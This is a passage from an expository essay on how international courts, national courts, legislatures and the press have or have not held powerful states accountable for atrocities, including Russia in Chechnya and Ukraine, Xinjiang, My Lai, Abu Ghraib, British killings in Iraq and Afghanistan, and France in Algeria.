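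Russia paid Isayeva. Its prosecutors reopened the case, then closed it again. In 2010 the court ruled on a second complaint from Katyr-Yurt and found that Russia had disregarded the first judgment's findings. General Vladimir Shamanov, who had commanded that part of the front, became commander of Russia's airborne forces in 2009 and later sat in parliament.

Most later cases ended the same way. The court typically awarded about €60,000 for each disappeared person, and for years Russia usually paid, but its prosecutors charged almost nobody. Families got the official finding of state responsibility that Russian courts had refused them, but the compensation was small enough for Russia to treat as a running cost.

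The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council could hardly have kept Russia as a member, but the expulsion also left victims with less legal recourse. The European Court of Human Rights cannot rule on anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022, and under a law passed in June 2022, Russian officials do not carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022.

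### Judgments on the war in Ukraine

UN monitors have verified about 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine between February 2022 and the end of 2025, and they believe the true number is considerably higher. More than 2,500 of those deaths were in 2025, the deadliest year for civilians since 2022. A UN commission of inquiry has concluded that Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity, including torture and enforced disappearances. Russia denies targeting civilians and did not cooperate with the commission.

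In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for killing and torturing civilians, for taking Ukrainian children to Russia, and for the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. The Kremlin said it considered the judgment void.

Ukraine also sued Russia at the ICJ. Vladimir Putin had justified the invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in its eastern regions, so Ukraine asked the court to rule, under the Genocide Convention, that the accusation was false. In March 2022 the judges ordered Russia by 13 votes to 2 to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. In February 2024 the court decided that it could rule on whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not on whether the invasion had violated the convention, which does not govern the use of force.

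### What the warrant has cost Putin

The ICC has publicly issued warrants for Putin and five other Russians. The Jerusalem Post reported that in December 2025, while American negotiators were discussing a blanket amnesty, the court's two deputy prosecutors said the six warrants would stand even if one were granted. Only a Security Council resolution could suspend them. France and the United Kingdom could each veto such a resolution, so Russia would, unusually, need the consent of other permanent members.

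The clearest cost has been to Putin's travel.

| Event | Was the host an ICC member? | What Putin did |
|---|---|---|
| G20, Bali, Nov 2022 (before the warrant) | No | Stayed away |
| BRICS, Johannesburg, Aug 2023 | Yes | Spoke by video |
| G20, New Delhi, Sept 2023 | No | Stayed away |
| Visit to Mongolia, Sept 2024 | Yes | Went |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro, Nov 2024 | Yes | Sent his foreign minister |
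| BRICS, Rio de Janeiro, July 2025 | Yes | Spoke by video |
| Meeting with Donald Trump, Alaska, Aug 2025 | No | Went |
| Regional summits, Tajikistan, Oct 2025 | Yes | Went |
| APEC, Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | No | Went |

The warrant explains why Putin stayed away from the Johannesburg and Rio summits of BRICS, a group of large developing countries, but it should not be blamed for every absence. He also missed summits in Bali and New Delhi, although neither Indonesia nor India had any duty to arrest him. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told a court in 2023 that Russia would regard an arrest as a declaration of war, and the two governments then agreed that Putin would not come. In June 2025 Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser, gave the warrant as a reason for missing the Rio summit and said that Brazil had been unable to take a clear position on it. BRICS matters to Putin because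 he presents it as an alternative to Western institutions.

Mongolia and Tajikistan, the two ICC members that received Putin, both depend heavily on Russia. Mongolia buys nearly all its fuel there. It asked the ICC for consultations a few days before the visit and argued that Putin had immunity unless Russia waived it. In October 2024 the judges found that the request had come too late for them to deal with it properly, rejected the immunity argument, and referred Mongolia to the Assembly of States Parties, according to JURIST's *ICC finds Mongolia violated Rome Statute by failing to arrest Putin* (2024). Tajikistan made the same immunity argument and also lost, as ZMINA's *International Criminal Court declares Tajikistan’s failure to execute arrest warrant for Putin* describes. The court referred it to the Assembly in May 2026 (Parliamentarians for Global Action, 2026). The Assembly cannot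 impose fines or trade penalties, and Tajikistan has since begun to leave the court.

Putin can still travel to most of the capitals he cares about. He appeared with Trump at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026 (Kimmins, 2026, *Trump Offers Shameless Gift to Putin at Dictator Party*). A week later, Trump said Putin "certainly can" attend the G20 summit due to open at Trump's golf resort in Florida on 14 December (Shalev, 2026, *Trump Says Putin Can Come to His Doral G20*).

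There is some evidence that the ICC warrant bothers Putin. Trump told reporters in November that Putin was unhappy about the court's cases against him, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *‘ICC cannot arrest heads of state.’ Trump defends Putin at White House* (2026), though Trump's own quarrel with the court makes his account less reliable. Russia's conviction of nine ICC officials in their absence also suggests that the warrant matters to Putin, since a government that thought it meaningless would have had less reason to prosecute them. But the warrant has not ended the war or visibly weakened Putin's hold on power.

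### Could Putin attend peace talks?

On 9 June 2026, ICC judges answered a question from a member state that was considering hosting peace talks with Putin. The published decision conceals the state's name, but Swissinfo's *ICC ruling limits Switzerland over Putin arrest warrant* (2026) reported that Switzerland must not let him in even for peace talks. *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?* (Maia, 2026) explains that, under the judges' reasoning, a member state may consult the court about a concrete difficulty in carrying out a request but may not suspend the arrest on its own while doing so.

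The judges left one opening, for a peace conference formally convened by the United Nations in a member state. If Putin attended as head of state, the host might have competing duties under the UN Charter, which the court could take into account when it later decided whether the host had broken the Rome Statute. The Moscow Times (2026) read this to mean that he might avoid detention, at least in the short term. In Maia's narrower reading, the duty to arrest remains, and the host would find out only afterwards whether the judges accepted its excuse. That is a large risk, though a government that wanted the talks badly enough would probably take it.

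### A tribunal for the decision to invade

The ICC cannot try Russians for aggression against Ukraine, so in June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal. JusticeInfo's *Tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) calls it the first international court created to try aggression since Nuremberg and Tokyo. The tribunal's jurisdiction comes from Ukraine's power to prosecute crimes on its territory.

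Under the tribunal's statute, Ukraine's prosecutor general sends evidence to the tribunal's prosecutor, who decides whether to investigate and then draws up an indictment for a judge to confirm. Functional immunity does not apply. But if the accused is a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, the judge cannot confirm the indictment and must suspend the case until that person leaves office or their state waives immunity. Meanwhile, the prosecutor can collect evidence but cannot use measures of constraint such as arrest.

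The tribunal may try people in their absence if it has taken all reasonable steps to bring them to court, and anyone convicted this way can demand a retrial. A judge must first confirm the indictment, which cannot happen for Putin while he is president. His generals can be tried in their absence, and so can Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister at the time of the invasion. The statute gives no immunity to defence ministers, past or present, although IWPR lists Shoigu among the officials with temporary immunity.

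The result is awkward because aggression is a crime of leaders and the rule protects the leader who gave the order. Delval (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for Ukraine*, defends the compromise as respect for the limits the ICJ set in the *Arrest Warrant* case. Ignoring those limits would also have given governments that dislike the tribunal an easy reason not to cooperate. Putin's position should be much weaker after he leaves office. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has now added aggression to its draft list of crimes that functional immunity does not cover, according to Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (2026).

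On 15 May 2026, 36 states and the European Union adopted an agreement to fund and manage the special tribunal for Ukraine. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* lists 34 Council members, including France and the United Kingdom, along with Australia and Costa Rica, but not the United States. At least 16 states must complete domestic procedures before the tribunal can start work. Ukraine became the tenth to do so on 25 November, after the United Kingdom and eight others, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Two days later, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister was urging the rest to hurry.

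The tribunal also needs money in hand for its first year and pledges for two more. Delval expected it to begin work in 2027. Anton Korynevych, a Ukrainian diplomat who worked on its creation, told IWPR that it could not hear a case before 2028. His estimate seems safer because the tribunal still has no judges.

In May 2026 Russia's parliament passed a law that lets the president send troops abroad to protect Russians detained or prosecuted by foreign or international courts. American law has allowed much the same since 2002 for Americans held by the ICC.

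Delval points out that Aron Trainin, the Soviet jurist at the London talks of 1945, helped formulate the crime for which Russians may now stand trial. The new tribunal can try only aggression against Ukraine, so it is limited to one side's crimes, as the Nuremberg tribunal was. France and the United Kingdom are helping to create it while their own leaders remain safe from an aggression charge at the ICC. This inconsistency makes it harder to persuade governments outside Europe that the rule against aggression is meant for everyone, although the invasion is no less illegal because of it.

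### China and a debate that never happened

From 2017 China held Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people from its western region of Xinjiang in what it calls vocational training centres. Some researchers estimate that it detained a million or more. China says that the centres taught job skills and countered extremism after a series of terrorist attacks, and that every trainee had left by the end of 2019.

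The most serious international finding on China's detentions in Xinjiang came from the UN human rights office under Michelle Bachelet. About 40 governments signed a letter asking her not to publish the report, but she released it on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended. Her staff had studied Chinese laws, official documents and satellite images, and had interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in the detention facilities. They found credible evidence of torture and sexual violence, and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. They did not accuse China of genocide, although the American government had. China called the report a smear based on disinformation.

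Western governments then asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate the report. Their draft did not condemn China or propose an investigation. On 6 October 2022 the council rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all with Muslim majorities, voted against. Somalia was the only member of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation to vote in favour. The Gambia, which had sued Myanmar over the Rohingya, abstained.

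China has no veto in that council, so it had to win the vote. Its loans and trade probably helped, but some of the governments that voted with it object on principle to resolutions about a single country, often because they fear being the next target. China had long been winning such votes. In 1995 the council's predecessor rejected by one vote a resolution on Chinese human rights abuses.

No state can sue China at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, as The Gambia sued Myanmar. China and the United States both joined the convention with reservations to the court's jurisdiction, like the one that ended Sudan's case against the Emirates. The Soviet Union withdrew its reservation in 1989, which is why Ukraine could sue Russia. Because the ICC is also limited to crimes committed at least partly on a member's territory, the inquiry into Xinjiang went no further than the first published finding.

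### The United States at two courts

Nicaragua won the most important international judgment against the United States. In the 1980s the Reagan administration armed the Contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's left-wing government and killed many civilians, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. The United States said it was acting in collective self-defence of El Salvador, where Nicaragua was arming guerrillas. After the ICJ found that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part in the case.

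In June 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' self-defence argument and ruled that it had used force unlawfully and owed compensation. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the Contras' atrocities, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington controlled the operations in which they took place. The same test of control later helped Serbia in the Srebrenica case. In October 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the claim in 1991 without receiving any compensation.

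In 1999, Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states at the ICJ over their bombing of the country. Because of the American reservation to the Genocide Convention, the court removed the case against the United States from its list within weeks. The cases against France and the United Kingdom lasted until 2004, when the judges found that Yugoslavia had not been entitled to bring them.

The war in Afghanistan put individual Americans at more direct risk of prosecution, because the country had joined the ICC in 2003. In November 2017 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces and Americans. She alleged that American soldiers had tortured or otherwise abused at least 54 prisoners and the CIA at least 24, mostly in 2003 and 2004. The CIA had held some of its prisoners in secret jails in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, which were also ICC members. The United States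 replied that it had investigated its own personnel.

A first panel of ICC judges refused to authorise the Afghanistan investigation in 2019. The appeals judges authorised all of it in March 2020, including alleged crimes linked to the Afghan war in European prisons. They ruled that the first panel should not have weighed whether an investigation would be in the interests of justice. In September 2021 the prosecutor, Karim Khan, narrowed the investigation by giving the allegations against Americans a low priority. It led to warrants in July 2025 for two Taliban leaders, over the persecution of women and girls, but none for Americans. Khan did not formally close the American allegations, so a later prosecutor could take them up. Mathari (2026), in *Dismissal of ICC prosecutor further fragilises the court*, reported in August that Khan had lost his post.

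The prisoners had more success in cases against countries that had helped the United States. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland had let the CIA hold and ill-treat two men on Polish territory, and awarded each of them €100,000. It later ruled against Lithuania and Romania too. The United States has never joined that court, so the only international judgments on the CIA's secret prisons are against American allies.

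No case against an American over the US operations of 2026 has reached either court. The ICC could examine any war crimes committed during the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, but not the decision to launch the operation. Washington called the operation law enforcement against an indicted drug trafficker, while the UN human rights office said it had undermined a fundamental principle of international law. The Security Council held an emergency meeting but took no action. Neither the United States nor Iran was a member of the ICC during their war. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution for crimes on its territory.

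### The United Kingdom closes its own case

The ICC's first prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, examined British conduct in Iraq and decided in 2006 not to open an investigation. He had information on fewer than 20 victims, which he thought too few for a court meant to deal with mass crimes. Human rights lawyers later submitted many more allegations, and his successor, Fatou Bensouda, reopened the examination in 2014.

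Her final report, in December 2020, found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had killed at least seven prisoners in 2003 and had tortured or abused dozens of others, some of them sexually. This standard of proof is well below what a conviction requires, but few prosecutors have made such a finding about the forces of a permanent member.

She stopped because the ICC is a court of last resort. British investigators had gone through thousands of allegations without bringing a prosecution, and although she was critical of their early work, she did not find enough evidence that they were shielding suspects. She warned that the lack of prosecutions did not mean the claims were false. British ministers wrongly presented the outcome as a vindication.

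Her decision was defensible under the statute, but it gives wealthy states an advantage. A government with enough lawyers and detectives can conduct a long inquiry that ends without charges, and outsiders can rarely prove that the inquiry was not genuine.

In *Al-Skeini*, in 2011, the European Court of Human Rights held that British troops in Basra had exercised enough authority for the European Convention to apply there. It also found that Britain had failed to investigate five killings properly. Britain paid the families €17,000 each. The court did not decide whether any soldier was guilty.

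### France in Rwanda and Algeria

France armed and trained the Rwandan army from 1990 and remained close to the government whose extremists organised the Rwandan genocide. In 2000 a panel appointed by the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, concluded that France had more influence over that government than anyone else but had not used it to stop attacks on Tutsi. A commission of French historians reached a similar view in 2021. It found that France bore "heavy and overwhelming" responsibilities, but it found no evidence of French complicity in genocide.

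The Rwanda tribunal could have tried French citizens for crimes in Rwanda in 1994, but it never charged any. The most serious allegation against French troops concerned Bisesero, in the western hills. A French patrol met Tutsi survivors there on 27 June 1994 and left, and militias killed hundreds of them before French soldiers returned three days later. French officers said they lacked the men and the orders to stay. French judges have dismissed the case, and no international prosecutor took it up.

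French conduct was far bloodier in the Algerian war. Historians commonly estimate that several hundred thousand Algerians died, while Algeria's government says 1.5 million. French forces tortured prisoners on a large scale. Algerian nationalists massacred European and Algerian civilians.

France argued that Algeria was part of its territory and therefore outside the UN's jurisdiction. When the General Assembly voted by 28 to 27 in September 1955 to discuss Algeria, the French delegation walked out, and the Assembly dropped the item two months later. It discussed the war again in later years and in 1960 recognised Algeria's right to self-determination, but it never set up an inquiry into torture by French forces. The best international evidence came from the Red Cross, which visited French camps and reported confidentially to the government. *Le Monde* published extracts from one of these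 reports in January 1960.

No international court could hear the Algerian prisoners' complaints. France did not ratify the European Convention on Human Rights until 1974, and by then its amnesties had ruled out trials at home. In 2001 a retired general, Paul Aussaresses, published a memoir describing how he had tortured and killed prisoners. French courts could not convict him of those acts, so they fined him and his publishers for justifying war crimes. The publishers complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2009 that France had violated their freedom of expression.

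## National courts, legislatures and the press as checks on powerful states

France began its amnesties for the Algerian war with a decree of 22 March 1962, days after the agreement that ended the fighting. It covered anything soldiers and police had done while suppressing the insurrection, and another decree covered the insurgents. A 1968 law extended the amnesty to French officers who had turned to terrorism to keep Algeria French. When a human rights group filed a complaint over General Aussaresses's memoir, France's highest court ruled in 2003 that the 1968 law covered his crimes. The court added that French law before 1994 recognised crimes against humanity only when committed for the Axis powers, the same limit the victors had written into the Nuremberg charter.

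The amnesties had a serious purpose, since part of the army had attempted a coup in 1961 and trials might have provoked another. But the torture had continued for years even though the public knew about it. Henri Alleg, a newspaper editor, smuggled an account of his own torture out of prison, and it sold tens of thousands of copies in 1958 before the government seized it.

Domestic checks can work only if evidence gets out despite efforts to hide it, and if someone has both the power and a reason to act on it. In France the evidence got out, but the ministers and judges who could have acted on it mostly did not want to.

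### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in Son My, South Vietnam, most of them in a hamlet the Army called My Lai 4. The Army put the deaths in the hamlet at 347, and a Vietnamese memorial lists 504 names for the whole village.

An Army inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers later worked out how officers had hidden the massacre. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, reported the killing the same day. The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, ordered a company back to count the dead, but the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled the order. Henderson then gathered 30 to 40 soldiers, praised them, and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. He reported that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians. In April a Vietnamese official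 passed on an allegation that Americans had killed more than 400 people, but Koster only asked Henderson to put his findings in writing.

The My Lai massacre became public through Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from men who were there. After leaving the Army, he wrote to President Nixon, the Pentagon and about 30 members of Congress on 29 March 1969. On 5 September the Army charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder without announcing how many people had died. The reporter Seymour Hersh published the number in November, and a week later a newspaper printed an Army photographer's pictures of the bodies. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Henry Kissinger that he would have liked to sweep the matter under the rug but that the photographs made this impossible.

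The Army had therefore begun to prosecute before any journalist wrote about My Lai. Publicity widened the case to the officers who had covered up the massacre, since the Army appointed Peers only after Hersh's first reports. Peers recommended disciplinary action against 30 officers, including two generals, according to Common Dreams (2008). The same article argues that Peers had a career motive for sparing General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, whose rules on free-fire zones some units had taken as permission to kill anyone who stayed in them.

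The Army charged 14 officers over the cover-up and dropped most of the charges. A court-martial acquitted Henderson. Koster lost a rank but never faced trial. Of the 26 men charged over the killings or the cover-up, only Calley was found guilty. The Army could not court-martial soldiers who had left the service, and the Justice Department did not prosecute them in civilian courts.

Congress both helped and hindered accountability. A House subcommittee led by F. Edward Hébert, a strong supporter of the Army, accused American diplomats as well as officers of suppressing evidence, according to a 1970 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. But Hébert refused to release his witnesses' testimony, so the judge at one sergeant's trial barred some of those witnesses from testifying for the prosecution. The jury acquitted the sergeant.

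In March 1971 a jury of six officers convicted Calley of murdering 22 people, and he received a life sentence. Three days after the verdict, Nixon moved him to house arrest. Public opinion, which is supposed to give these checks their force, helped Calley. Telegrams to the White House ran 100 to 1 in favour of leniency, and 79 per cent of Americans told pollsters they disagreed with the verdict. Some thought Calley innocent, and others thought him a scapegoat for his superiors. The Army cut his sentence to 20 years and then to 10, and he was free on parole by the end of 1974.

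### Abu Ghraib

In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an American military policeman in Iraq, gave Army investigators a disc of photographs showing guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The Army opened an investigation within a day and announced it in a short press release that attracted little notice. CBS obtained some of the pictures but held them for two weeks at the request of General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who feared for troops and hostages there. The network broadcast them on 28 April, when it learned that the journalist Seymour Hersh was about to publish the story.

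Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers of offences connected with the prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib, none of them above the rank of staff sergeant. Charles Graner, whom prosecutors described as the ringleader, received the longest sentence, ten years, and served six and a half. The only officer to stand trial, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan, was acquitted of mistreating prisoners. The jury convicted him only of disobeying an order not to discuss the investigation, and a general later threw out that conviction. The prison's commander, Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, was demoted, and the colonel in charge of intelligence there paid a fine.

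The Pentagon maintained that no policy had allowed the abuse. In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that harsh methods that Donald Rumsfeld had approved for Guantánamo Bay, such as stress positions and forced nudity, had influenced interrogations in Iraq. Photographs are good evidence against the guards in them but weak evidence against a minister who signed a memo. American military law also makes it hard to convict commanders for what their troops do. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Yamashita Tomoyuki to death for failing to control his soldiers. But at the trial of Calley's captain, Ernest Medina, the judge told the jury that it could convict him of his men's killings only if he had actually known about them, and the jury acquitted him.

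### Detention and torture in American courts

The Bush administration chose Guantánamo, an American naval base in Cuba, partly because it expected judges to have no power there. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2004. In June 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, it ruled five to three that the military commissions set up to try prisoners violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. The Court applied an article of the conventions that also bans cruel treatment. Violating that article was a crime under American law, so the ruling gave CIA interrogators reason to fear prosecution. That September, Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret prisons and moved 14 men from them to Guantánamo.

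In October 2006 Congress came to the administration's aid by authorising new commissions, stopping prisoners from asking a court to review their detention, and narrowing the war crimes law retroactively to 1997. In *Boumediene v. Bush*, in June 2008, the Supreme Court voted five to four to restore the right to review, overruling both the president and Congress on a wartime policy. Within months a judge found too little evidence to hold Lakhdar Boumediene and ordered his release after almost seven years in detention. Appeals judges later made such cases much harder for prisoners to win.

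People who sued over their torture did far worse. At the end of 2003, Macedonian police detained Khaled El-Masri, a German whom the CIA had mistaken for a terrorist, and the CIA flew him to a prison in Afghanistan. American judges dismissed his case because they decided it could not go ahead without evidence covered by the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. Newspapers had already described his ordeal in detail. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2012, but its ruling was against Macedonia, not the United States.

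The United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian, to Syria in 2002, where jailers tortured him. Canada apologised for its part and paid him C$10.5 million. An American appeals court dismissed his suit by seven votes to four, holding that Congress would have to create a right to sue in such cases. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, eight years after the European Court of Human Rights ruled on what happened there.

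Judges were therefore willing to decide how the government must treat prisoners it still held, who were seeking a hearing or release. They were rarely willing to decide whether it owed anything to people it had already tortured, which would have meant judging officials' past decisions.

### British inquiries

Baha Mousa, a 26-year-old hotel worker, died in British custody in Basra in September 2003 with 93 injuries. Seven soldiers faced a court-martial. Corporal Donald Payne admitted inhumane treatment and went to prison for a year, and the court cleared the others. The judge said soldiers had closed ranks. A public inquiry reported in 2011 that many soldiers had assaulted the prisoners or known about it, but no further prosecutions followed. The inquiry also criticised the Ministry of Defence for letting knowledge of a 1972 ban on hooding and similar methods fade.

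The inquiry also exposed a gap in the ministry's records. The Independent's *MoD deletes data on Afghan tours* reported that staff routinely wiped the computers of regiments returning from Afghanistan and that the ministry had no established way of archiving the data.

Some allegations against British troops were false. Another public inquiry found in 2014 that Iraqi witnesses had lied when they said soldiers murdered prisoners after a battle in 2004, and a tribunal later struck off the best-known lawyer representing Iraqi claimants. Ministers used both episodes to argue that lawyers were hounding innocent soldiers.

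The allegations about Afghanistan are harder to dismiss, because British officers made some of them at the time. Prospect's *A failed military police investigation?* (2026) describes a note from March 2011 in which a member of a special forces unit allegedly called it standard procedure to kill all "fighting age males" on raids, even after restraining them. The director of special forces learned of the concern the next month. The law required commanders to tell the military police about circumstances suggesting a serious crime, but he did not. He signed a document agreeing with legal advice that the use of force was lawful, and the notes went into storage.

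Lawsuits in 2014 prompted a military police investigation, Operation Northmoor. It examined 675 allegations and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. A smaller investigation looked into an October 2012 raid in which a soldier shot dead a 12-year-old boy and three teenagers. Their families said the four were unarmed and drinking tea. Police referred the soldier to prosecutors on suspicion of murder, but they thought the evidence was insufficient.

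The British government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave, in December 2022, after a BBC programme reported 54 suspicious killings in Afghanistan by one unit of the SAS, an army special forces regiment. The Ministry of Defence had called the programme's conclusions unjustified. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable working for the inquiry, considers Operation Northmoor, the Royal Military Police investigation, a failure, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*. His report is preliminary and makes no finding that anyone was unlawfully killed.

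The inquiry can compel evidence, but it depends on the ministry for most of it. In September 2026 the ministry revealed that it had another 97 million documents, of which it thought about 1,200 might be relevant, and apologised for being slow to explain why they had suddenly appeared (Barker, 2026, *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*). In October *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (Overton, 2026) reported an investigator's claim that superiors had kept key evidence from being examined. Most SAS personnel whom the inquiry approached have refused to answer questions, according to *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (Overton, 2026). The inquiry has heard other special forces witnesses behind closed doors for national security reasons (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, 2025,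 *Financial Report*).

The best remaining evidence may be about 10,000 photographs from the raids. Experts are comparing some of them with the soldiers' reports and checking whether the same weapon appears on several raids, which could mean that soldiers planted it beside the dead (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026*, 2026). On 11 November Xinhua, relaying the BBC, reported that the inquiry had released pictures of dead men in beds, apparently shot in the head. The inquiry's lead lawyer, Oliver Glasgow, said they seemed to contradict the SAS account. The inquiry had cost £58 million by mid-September, according to Overton's *£58m and counting* (2026), and it has still published no findings on the killings.

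Parliament meanwhile made later cases harder to bring. Under the Overseas Operations Act 2021, prosecutors should charge soldiers over events abroad more than five years earlier only in exceptional cases, and they need the attorney general's consent. The House of Lords forced the government to exempt genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture from this presumption against prosecution. The act also stops courts from hearing most civil claims after six years, with some extra time for people who learn late that they have a claim. This limit matters because lawsuits, not the army, got the Afghan killings investigated. It would not have blocked the 2014 lawsuits over deaths in 2011, but it would have blocked Afghan villagers who needed longer to find a British lawyer.

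### What Congress can stop

Since 1997 a law passed by Congress, known as the Leahy law after Senator Patrick Leahy, has barred American aid to foreign military and police units if there is credible information that they have committed gross violations such as murder, torture or rape. Aid can resume if the foreign government brings the culprits to justice. American officials check each unit before it receives training or equipment, so a unit can lose American support because of a report by a local newspaper or human rights group.

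But the executive both judges the evidence and applies the penalty. In 2010 the Obama administration reportedly cut off aid to about half a dozen Pakistani units after a video appeared to show soldiers shooting blindfolded men. For Israel the State Department has used a separate procedure that involves more senior officials. In 2024 it found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the Gaza war, but it accepted that Israel had dealt with all five. One was Netzah Yehuda, a battalion whose soldiers had bound and gagged a 78-year-old Palestinian American on a cold night in 2022. He was found dead, and Israel disciplined officers without bringing criminal charges. Charles Blaha, a former head of the department's vetting office, said he knew of no Israeli unit that had ever lost aid under the law. The department denied having a double standard. The law also doesn't cover weapons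 that a government buys with its own money, so it had little effect on Saudi Arabia's air war in Yemen.

Congress can also investigate. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began studying the CIA's prisons, after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA secretly searched a computer network that the committee's staff were using, and its director later apologised. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages but left the full report of some 6,700 pages classified. The committee counted 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had held at least 26 of them wrongly by its own standards. It also concluded that torture had not produced the intelligence the CIA claimed, and that the agency had misled the White House and Congress. The CIA admitted mistakes but denied systematically misleading anyone, and Republican members objected that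 the staff had interviewed no CIA officers.

The Justice Department had closed its own inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone, and did not reopen it. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had publicly confirmed the use of waterboarding, went to prison for revealing a colleague's identity to a reporter. The Senate report still influenced the law. In 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to methods in the Army's published manual. President Obama had already imposed this limit by executive order, but making it a statute meant that a later president could not lift it alone.

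Stopping a war is harder. In the spring of 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, the Senate by 54 to 46 and the House by 247 to 175. President Trump vetoed the resolution, calling it unnecessary and dangerous, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. That July he vetoed three more resolutions, against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In practice, a president needs only 34 senators to carry on. Congressional pressure may have had some effect earlier, because the Pentagon stopped refuelling Saudi aircraft in November 2018, weeks before the Senate first voted to withdraw.

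Congress can restrain a president more effectively by withholding money. American bombing had killed tens of thousands of Cambodian civilians by June 1973, when Congress voted to cut off funding for it and Nixon vetoed the bill. Congress then added a deadline to legislation he needed to keep the government running. He signed it, and the bombing ended on 15 August. The Security Council could not have done this, because the United States would have vetoed any resolution to stop the bombing.

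### Russia and China

Russia had a fairly free press during its first war in Chechnya, from 1994 to 1996. The television channel NTV showed the destruction of Grozny, soldiers' mothers went to the front to bring their sons home, and Boris Yeltsin, facing an election, started peace talks. The army's defeats also mattered, so press coverage was only part of the reason. When the second war began in 1999, the government kept most reporters away from the fighting. In 2001 the state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV.

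A Russian court convicted a colonel, Yuri Budanov, in 2003 for strangling an 18-year-old Chechen woman. But few other Russian soldiers went to prison for crimes in Chechnya, and families turned to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Memorial, Russia's best-known human rights group, collected evidence and helped to bring many of their cases. In December 2021 Russian courts ordered its main organisations to dissolve, officially for breaking the rules on labelling "foreign agents". A prosecutor also accused Memorial of portraying the Soviet Union as a terrorist state.

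Eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's parliament made it a crime to spread "false information" about the army, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. "Discrediting" the army brings a fine the first time and can bring prison the second. In July 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a local councillor, to seven years for saying at a council meeting that children were dying in Ukraine. Ilya Yashin, an opposition politician, was sentenced to eight and a half years for online comments about the killings at Bucha. The government says these laws protect troops from enemy propaganda. Russians can still find foreign reports with some effort, but anyone who tries to use them in a court, a newspaper or an election risks prison.

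China has never allowed an official inquiry into how its army killed hundreds, and possibly thousands, of people around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Communist Party supervises the courts, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly denounced judicial independence as a Western error. In 2019 someone leaked hundreds of pages of internal documents about the camps in Xinjiang to the New York Times. They describe a county official, Wang Yongzhi, who quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. The party punished him. China called the reporting a smear. Like the British officers of 2011, Wang acted on his doubts, but no journalist, judge or legislator in China could then take up the matter.

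### Do democracies kill fewer people?

Most statistical studies find that democratic checks restrain governments from mass killing at home. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examined 126 cases of civil war and regime collapse between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or the mass killing of political opponents. Autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to start such killing, after allowing for factors such as earlier genocides and exclusionary ideology. The study compares countries already in crisis, so it misses any effect democracy has in preventing crises. It also can't rule out that whatever makes a country democratic also makes it less violent. Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey's *To Kill or to Protect* (2008) comes closer to testing the checks themselves. It found that larger security forces were associated with a higher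 risk of genocide where the executive was unconstrained, and a lower risk where institutions constrained it.

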